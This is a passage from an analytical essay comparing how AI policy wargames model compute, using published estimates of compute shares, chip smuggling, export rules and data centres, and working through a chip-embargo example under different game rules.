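| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
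| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

The five together used less than 40 per cent of the world's compute, compared with about 90 per cent for the five largest factions in "Optimal China". Real compute could still become somewhat more concentrated. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If both continued to grow at those rates, OpenAI's share would reach about 19 per cent by the end of 2027, within the 15 to 20 per cent that Dean expected for the leading company.

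DeepMind's range contains all of OpenAI's, so outsiders can't be sure which had more compute. This is another reason to give players only a range for their rivals' totals.

The companies that own AI compute are a different group from those that use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute. By Epoch AI's count, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most of the games have no player for a cloud company, but a cloud company that refused to renew a lease could do more damage to OpenAI or Anthropic than most of the attacks in these games.

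Laboratories also rent compute from each other. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals almost half of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. Companies in the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation can't sell or lease compute, so a laboratory with more chips than its customers need can't make such a deal.

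### China's share under different counts

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, because many of its chips are less powerful. A game that used these chip counts but treated all chips as equally fast would almost double China's share of compute.

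China's share also depends on whether smuggled and rented chips are counted. Chinese companies legally owned about 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 6 per cent of the 20 million sold, according to a New York Times article quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is another 660,000, which brings the share to 9 per cent. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's compute. If that was also true at the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use a little over 2.2 million H100 equivalents, or 11 per cent. The AI Futures Project's figure of 12 per cent is therefore reasonable for all the chips Chinese companies can use, but it is about twice the share they legally own.

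The difference between rented compute and smuggled servers matters most when a game lets somebody take compute away. The US government can order a Malaysian data centre to cut off a Chinese customer, but it can't easily reach a smuggled server in Shanghai.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye estimate that it has 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 per cent as many as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

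Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. These indicate how much heat the building can get rid of and therefore how much power its computers can draw. They then assumed the buildings held the chips Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

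The result could be between 36,000 and 141,000, a fourfold range even though the site is visible from space. An intelligence estimate in a game could realistically have a range this wide. The figure may also make Huawei look stronger than it is, because software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. Developers in China still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

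China is much less short of buildings and power than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of Chinese data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. The United States therefore has a little more than twice China's data-centre capacity but about seven times its AI compute. This fits DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L's expectation that chips limit China, but it counts against their decision to combine chips and electricity in one number. Published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, though, so a designer shouldn't rely heavily on the capacity ratio.

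### Building time, strikes and worn-out chips

Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is twice the delay in the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation.

Even neighbouring buildings can take very different lengths of time to start running once their structures are finished. Two at Horinger were structurally complete by February 2025, apart from some cooling towers on one. One building was running by June 2025, the other only in May 2026. Satellite images can't show whether the later one was waiting for cooling equipment, chips or something else. A designer could reproduce this variation by making players roll for the length of the last stage of construction instead of giving every project the same delay.

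Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold during one two-year turn. But Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centres, either running or under construction in July 2026, accounted for only 27 per cent of deployed compute, or about 12 million H100 equivalents.

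This makes the missile strikes in "Optimal China" harder to believe. An attacker that destroyed all of those sites would remove roughly a quarter of the world's compute, some of which was not yet running. To destroy half, it would have to find and hit many smaller data centres too. The list may omit some large sites, so the real figure could be higher. Even so, a facilitator should probably make the first few strikes much more effective than later ones.

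Chips wear out too slowly to matter much while supply keeps growing. They last several years, though exactly how long is disputed, and Epoch AI expects retirements to have little effect on the world total. If the stock triples every year, chips more than four years old make up only about 1 per cent of it. Leaving out wear, as the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation does, is a reasonable simplification at real growth rates. It becomes a serious mistake if growth is slow or an embargo stops deliveries, because a player then has to rely on ageing chips.

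### The size of a training run

Developers now publish little about the size of their training runs. The largest run in an older Epoch AI summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. According to the summary, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review suggests that this growth may have paused.

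We can use the Grok 4 figure to estimate how long a run takes and what it costs. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on paper. Suppose a laboratory uses 200,000 of them and gets 30 per cent of that speed in practice. The run takes about 48 days:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 4.2 million seconds

The cost of the run depends on the rent for the chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Dividing that by the average of its compute at the start and end of the year gives about $15,000 a year for each H100 equivalent. The run would cost about $400 million at that price, and $1.3 billion at the highest price implied by Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, about $50,000 a year.

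These rough figures suggest that some runs could start and finish within a three-month round. They also show that one run costs far less than a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100 equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, and cost about $35 billion. If a game priced a data centre at only two or three times as much as a training run, it would push players far too strongly towards construction. A laboratory that does a training run mainly gives up the other work it could have done with the same chips during those weeks.

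### Research, customers and safety

OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly equally between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI, and gave research a larger share in 2024. If final training runs took the 9.6 per cent of research spending that Denain and Wu estimated, OpenAI's compute went roughly like this:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% |
| Experiments, training data and unreleased models | 45% |
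| Final training runs of released models | 5% |

Intelligence Rising and the proposed successor to The Endgame both require much too little compute for deployment. Dean expected the leading laboratory to use only 28 per cent of its compute for customers in 2026, so players who follow his forecast will have too much left for research. Gan's model starts with 45 per cent for customers, which is much closer to the real share.

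Laboratories can't always move this compute back to research. Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may not control the chips. Counting these arrangements differently can change estimates of a developer's compute by about 10 to 25 per cent. This possible lack of control is a reason to limit how much compute players can move between uses in one turn.

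Deployment capacity can also grow faster than the number of H100 equivalents. By Epoch AI's measure, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold. A game that gives each chip one speed for every purpose would miss this improvement. Demand appears to be growing even faster, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), so better chips don't necessarily free any compute for research.

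There is no comparable figure for safety research. Gan's 5 per cent, Dean's 3 to 5 per cent of selected uses and the rise from 4 to 9 per cent in the AI Futures Project's story are all assumptions. Even 5 per cent of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 would be about 87,000 H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole of Horinger. Designers have to choose the share for safety research without evidence, so they should at least run the game with several values.

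### Export rules in late 2026

The United States tightened its chip rules on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

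The US government said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on physical chip shipments by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the licensing rule appeared.

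This rule would be an unusual shock in almost any game because, unlike an embargo on shipments, it takes away compute that a laboratory is already using. With three-month turns, the Chinese player would have one turn's warning. None of the four kinds of export control described earlier (a cap, a higher price, a delay or a ban on sales) has this effect, so a designer who wants it needs to record rented compute separately.

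Legal chip sales have also differed from what most games assume. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since December 2025, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

In the games, China usually buys as many chips as the other side permits, but a real Chinese government may turn chips away, perhaps to protect its own chipmakers. Letting in those 600,000 chips would add about a third to the legal and smuggled compute that China had at the end of 2025, so China's decision alone could greatly change how much compute it has.

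### Smuggling and China's own chips

Smuggling is too large to leave out of the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports another estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

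Games make enforcement too easy when a successful inspection reveals everything. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald writes that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. A more realistic inspection might give the player a count with some chips missing and leave the player to work out why.

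China's own factories can't yet make up for what it fails to import. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly only about 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

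Export controls on chipmaking also keep Huawei on older manufacturing processes. It hopes to compensate by stacking circuits, but the first AI chip to do this won't arrive until 2030. A Chinese player who invests in factories should therefore not expect to replace imports by the next turn. In the Warsaw game, China answered American controls by speeding up its own chip production, and the facilitator should have allowed only a small effect at first.

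### Money and the effects of a market fall

Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The market research firm IDC gives much lower figures, with $318 billion for 2025 and $1 trillion only by 2029, according to *Weekly*. The two series probably count different things, so it's safer for a designer to take a company's budget and the world total from the same one.

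The imaginary Chinese programme in Two Moonshots has $200 billion, about a fifth of the world's yearly spending on AI. At Horinger's cost of about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, this could in principle buy another 2.5 million, more than China's whole stock at the end of 2025. But by March 2026 Huawei had sold only about 907,000 of its 910C chips, or about 690,000 H100 equivalents. The programme would therefore run out of chips to buy long before it had spent its money, unless it could import them.

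Horinger also cost nearly 60 per cent more per unit of compute than New Carlisle, which cost about $50,000 per unit. The two sites use different chips, so export controls may not explain the whole difference. The difference still suggests that a game rule making compute 25 per cent more expensive for China may be too mild.

Money and compute also reinforce each other in reality, as they do in the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. A game with a fixed price for compute leaves out the effect of players' purchases on that price.

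A sharp fall in AI companies' share prices would make it harder for them to raise money, and it would affect companies differently. Google owns its chips and can keep using them even if it stops buying more. OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep paying rent, so either might lose compute it already uses if it could no longer raise money. In the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, a company keeps all its compute even when it has no capital left, so the game leaves out this risk.

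Such a fall would slow the growth of the world's compute without reversing it. Suppose the stock triples from 20 million to 60 million H100 equivalents during 2026, and each dollar buys 30 per cent more compute in 2027. With the same spending, companies would add 52 million in 2027. If investors' fears cut spending in half, they would still add 26 million, and the total would grow by 43 per cent. A game in which a market crash stops all progress at once is therefore too harsh, unless it concerns a single laboratory that depends on outside money.

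A single event can also affect several resources. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, probably would not derail the growth of compute, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment in AI from the Gulf states. An event card for such a crisis should both delay construction and reduce capital, while leaving players' existing chips untouched.

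## One chip embargo played under different resource rules

An invented laboratory has 100 units of compute and receives 25 more at the end of each quarter. It gives 60 per cent of its compute to a training run, 15 per cent to safety research and 25 per cent to deployment. The run needs 225 unit-quarters, where a unit-quarter is the work one unit does in a quarter. If nobody interferes, the run gets 60 unit-quarters in the first quarter, 75 in the second and 90 in the third, which completes it.

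Suppose a foreign government imposes a chip embargo on the first day. The table shows how much work the run gets each quarter under the embargo and under other shocks a designer might choose instead. If the price of chips doubles, the laboratory's budget stays fixed, so only 12.5 units arrive each quarter.

| What happens | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Later | Run ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
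| No embargo | 60 | 75 | 90 | | | 3 quarters |
| Deliveries stop | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 | | 3.75 |
| The price doubles | 60 | 67.5 | 75 | 22.5 | | 3.27 |
| A strike destroys half the starting stock, deliveries continue | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 15 | 4.17 |
| A strike destroys half the starting stock and deliveries stop | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 105 | 7.5 |
| Deliveries stop, but deployment compute moves to the run | 85 | 85 | 55 | | | 2.65 |

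The embargo alone delays the run by about ten weeks. The strike alone delays it by about fifteen, even though new chips keep arriving. But if the laboratory goes on to a second run of the same size, the embargo causes the longer delay. The laboratory finishes both runs in 5 quarters if undisturbed, about 6.4 after the strike and about 7.5 under the embargo. Strikes will therefore look more effective than embargoes in a game that ends with the first finished model, but less effective in a longer game.

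Together, the two shocks cause a delay of 4.5 quarters, although their separate delays add up to only 1.9, because recovery from the strike depends on new deliveries. Event cards that each add a fixed delay would greatly understate the combined delay.

In the last row, the laboratory finishes earlier than it would have without the embargo. It needs only 75 units on the run to keep the original date. It can get the extra 15 by moving three-fifths of its deployment compute or by stopping safety research altogether.

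### Chips already on order and the length of a turn

All this assumes that the embargo stops chips already on their way. If it covers only new orders, and chips take two quarters to arrive, the laboratory still receives the deliveries due at the end of the first and second quarters. The run doesn't use any later deliveries, so it finishes on time. The embargo wouldn't slow the laboratory until the second run, which would take 2.5 quarters instead of 2. This may be the more realistic case, because Epoch AI's estimate of the delay for purchased chips is also about half a year.

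The length of a turn can hide the delay as well. This table shows the turn in which the run finishes.

| What happens | Three-month turns | Six-month turns | One-year turns | Two-year turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Deliveries stop | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| The price doubles | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Strike, deliveries continue | 5th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Strike, deliveries stop | 8th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
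| Deployment compute moves to the run | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 1st |

With two-year turns, all six rows look the same, and with six-month turns the embargo still makes no visible difference to this run. With three-month turns the effect is visible, but a doubled price looks as harmful as a complete stop. If a rival were due to finish after 3.5 quarters, the embargo would let it overtake the laboratory, but at any of these turn lengths the rival would appear to tie at best.

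A game takes longer to play when each turn covers less game time. A two-year round of Intelligence Rising lasts about thirty minutes, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. If each round covered three months and still lasted thirty minutes, the same two years would take about four hours to play.

### The embargo as a loss of research points

Intelligence Rising uses one score for researchers, data and compute, so the facilitator has to turn the embargo into a loss of points. Over a two-year turn, the embargo cuts the training the laboratory could do from 900 unit-quarters, enough for four runs like this one, to 480, enough for a little over two.

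Suppose the laboratory has six points. One facilitator might decide that two of them represent chips and remove half of those, leaving five points and reducing the chance of finishing a single project from 91 to 87 per cent. Another might reason that researchers and data are useless without chips and halve the whole score, reducing the chance to 70 per cent. Both rulings are defensible, but the players would see only the new score and wouldn't know which assumption produced it.

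The pooled score also leaves out the best replies to an embargo. A company can't divert chips from serving customers, because finished products in Intelligence Rising need no research capacity. It can hire more researchers, which raises the score as if the company had gained chips.

### The embargo as a change in share

A share of world compute shows who is ahead but not how fast anyone is going. Suppose the laboratory's 100 units are a tenth of the world's 1,000, and the world normally adds 250 a quarter. After three deliveries the position is:

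| What happens | Laboratory's compute | World compute | Share | Run ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 175 | 1,750 | 10% | 3 quarters |
| Embargo on this laboratory, others buy its chips | 100 | 1,750 | 5.7% | 3.75 |
| Chip production stops for everyone | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 3.75 |
| Strikes halve everyone's stock and production stops | 50 | 500 | 10% | 7.5 |

Three of the four rows have the same share, but the run takes two and a half times as long in one of them as in another. This matters for the AI Futures Project exercise, where AI abilities advance at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. If a war closed Taiwan's factories, every player's share could stay about the same, and the AI would keep improving on schedule unless the facilitator remembered to slow it down.

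When an embargo targets one laboratory, the share reflects a setback that a count of the laboratory's own chips would not show, because the undelivered chips go to its rivals. The laboratory still has its 100 units, but its position in the race is much worse.

### The embargo in a count of chip output

Two of the indices in the CNAS game track yearly chip output and demand. If the embargoed chips go to other buyers instead of the laboratory, neither index changes. If the chipmaker can't find other buyers and cuts production, output falls by a tenth on the figures above, but demand doesn't fall, because the laboratory still wants the chips. An accident at a factory would have the same effect on both indices.

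This kind of index is better suited to the countries and companies that make chips. It would show lost sales damaging a chipmaker's finances, which a game about laboratories would probably leave out. An embargo in the CNAS game could also fail outright, especially if one country imposed it alone, whereas the embargo in the invented example always works. If a fifth of the usual deliveries got through in that example, the run would take about 3.5 quarters instead of 3.75, and the embargo would have two-thirds of its full effect.

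### The embargo as a price rise

The AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation represents a damaged supply chain by making compute more expensive, so its natural version of the embargo is the milder one, in which the run takes 3.27 quarters. To stop deliveries completely, a designer would have to write a custom scenario, which the software allows, and block purchases from the unused part of the national pool. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L may later add hardware sharing as an action. In the example, a loan of 25 units from a friendly company to the laboratory on the first day would cancel the delay.

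A price rise reduces compute more in the model by Jensen and colleagues, because rivals start with no chips and buy everything at once. In the worked case with θ at 2, doubling the price from half to full cuts each rival's compute by 47 per cent. The laboratory in this section, which already has 100 units, would have only 17 per cent less compute than normal in the third quarter. The model suits a race between companies building from scratch, but it exaggerates the effect of a price rise on companies that already have large stocks of chips.

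The model by Jensen and colleagues can't represent a complete embargo, even though the embargoing government may want to drive its rival out. They note that rivals in the model can neither enter the contest nor fully leave it, and that the model is likely to be a poor guide to situations where a rival would prefer to produce nothing.

### The embargo as a game master's ruling

In The Endgame, one team could announce the embargo in the same round that the laboratory announced a new model. No rule connected the two, so the game master had to decide whether the model still appeared. The game master might cancel the training run if they thought of chips as fuel, or let it finish if they thought of them as machinery. A ten-week delay would be close to the calculated result, but the game had only three rounds, so there was hardly any way to represent it.

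Contrary Research's game gives its language model slightly more information. The Chinese team's sheet, *People's Republic of China*, lists a "Compute Parity" score of 35, which measures how close China is to matching American compute. Suppose the score is China's compute as a percentage of America's, and that both countries normally add 25% of their starting compute every three months. If an embargo stops China's growth while America's continues, the score should fall to about 23 after one six-month round and 17.5 after two, even though China has lost no chips. A game master that lowered the score only for lost chips would leave it at 35.

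Unlike the arithmetic, a ruling can account for how other players react. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

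The increased odds of a Chinese invasion could matter more than the ten weeks. If China invaded and chip production stopped, an American laboratory with the same starting position would also take 3.75 quarters, so the embargo would have gained the Americans no time in the race. However, the increase was the moderator's judgement, and another moderator might have expected China to put its effort into smuggling or domestic factories instead.

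### The designs side by side

| Design | When new capacity becomes useful | What players can save | What rivals can't see | Does revenue buy compute? | Does safety use the same resource? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Endgame | Game master decides | Nothing counted | No published rule | No | No |
| Contrary Sim | Game master decides | Four scores carry over | Actions and scores | No rule | No rule |
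| Intelligence Rising | Next turn | Budget, but not research capacity | Secret research and one of two actions | Indirectly, through the budget | Yes |
| CNAS chip game | No installation step | Indices carry over | No published rule | No laboratories | No safety research |
| AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation | At once for purchases, a year for infrastructure | Compute and capital | Choices, until everyone has chosen | Yes | No |
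| Compute-pricing model | At once | Nothing, since there is one choice | Nothing | No | Yes |

This section leaves out the AI Futures Project's exercise because too little is public about its rules. In Two Moonshots, players could only recommend an embargo to the president.

None of the six designs has a published rule for chips that a laboratory has ordered but not received, so an embargo in any of them either takes effect immediately or waits for someone to rule on it. A real embargo, however, may first affect a training run that hasn't started yet. A designer could account for this by adding one box to each player's sheet for deliveries due next turn.

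Whether the embargo does permanent harm depends on whether unspent money carries over between turns. Suppose the embargo blocks four deliveries and then ends, leaving the laboratory with 100 units instead of 200. The laboratory catches up immediately if it has kept its money and the chipmaker can supply all the missing chips at once, but it stays 100 units behind if the rules cancel unspent money each turn. In the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, a company can save only until its capital reaches 100. In Intelligence Rising, saving can be too attractive, because a company that finds nothing to buy may win on its budget alone.

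Secrecy makes it hard for the government to know whether its embargo is working. If its intelligence agency estimates the laboratory's stock at 75 to 125 units, a range about as wide as Epoch AI's for OpenAI, the run could take from 3 to 5 quarters without new deliveries. With 125 units, the embargo doesn't delay the run past its original date. Players of Contrary Research's game talk openly, then bargain in private and submit their actions in secret, so a team can publicly threaten an embargo and never impose it. In the compute-pricing model, each rival knows what the others can do, so none of them can bluff.

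### What the laboratory gives up

The designs differ most in what the laboratory gives up to finish the run on time. Moving all the deployment compute takes 25 units away from customers for 2.65 quarters, or about 66 unit-quarters. If a chip in deployment earns half the price of a new one each year, as in the example near the start, the lost revenue would have bought about eight units, or four if chips cost twice as much. Under a complete embargo it would buy none until deliveries resumed, so the laboratory loses less by abandoning customers, at least if it wants money only for chips.

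In practice, a laboratory also has to pay staff and lenders, and customers who lose service may not come back. In a dynamic economic model published by RAND, a leading and a following economy each gain experience from deployment that improves their technology, as well as money for more infrastructure. A laboratory that stopped serving customers would lose that experience, even if there were no chips to buy with the revenue.

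None of the six designs reduces a laboratory's income for moving chips from customers to training. In the simulation, companies earn income from all their compute, whatever they use it for, and in Intelligence Rising, teams earn income from a product when they finish it. Because players lose no income in designs that allow this move, their choice to make it is weak evidence of what a real company would do.

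The laboratory's other source of 15 units is safety research. If it keeps its original percentages, it does 56 unit-quarters of safety research before the run ends, whether the run takes 3 quarters or 7.5, so an embargo alone delays the model without making it less well tested. If the laboratory moves all its deployment compute to the run, it has time for only 40 unit-quarters, even though safety keeps its full 15 per cent. If it takes the 15 units from safety instead, it does no safety research.

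The laboratory's customers would notice if it took their compute away, but outsiders might never learn that it had stopped safety research. Cutting safety is therefore more tempting in a game with secret allocations than in one where everybody sees the totals. It is even more tempting in Intelligence Rising, where safety shares its capacity with other research but not with deployment. A company hit by an embargo can try to hire more researchers, but it can only move existing capacity to its main project by taking it from safety or its other projects. If facilitators see embargoes lead to safety cuts, the reason may be that the rules gave players few other things to cut.

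Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that military conflict late in their games reduced data-centre capacity and AI talent, destroyed safety research and gave teams a strong reason to rush to deployment. The strike in the invented example destroys only chips. If it also destroyed earlier safety results, the laboratory would have to repeat that work with half the compute.

An embargo also increases the delay that added safety work causes to a training run. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the worried company moves an extra 5 per cent of its compute to safety. If the laboratory here did the same and took the compute from its training run, the run would be delayed by two and a half weeks with normal deliveries, but by almost four and a half weeks under the embargo, because no new chips would arrive to make up the difference.
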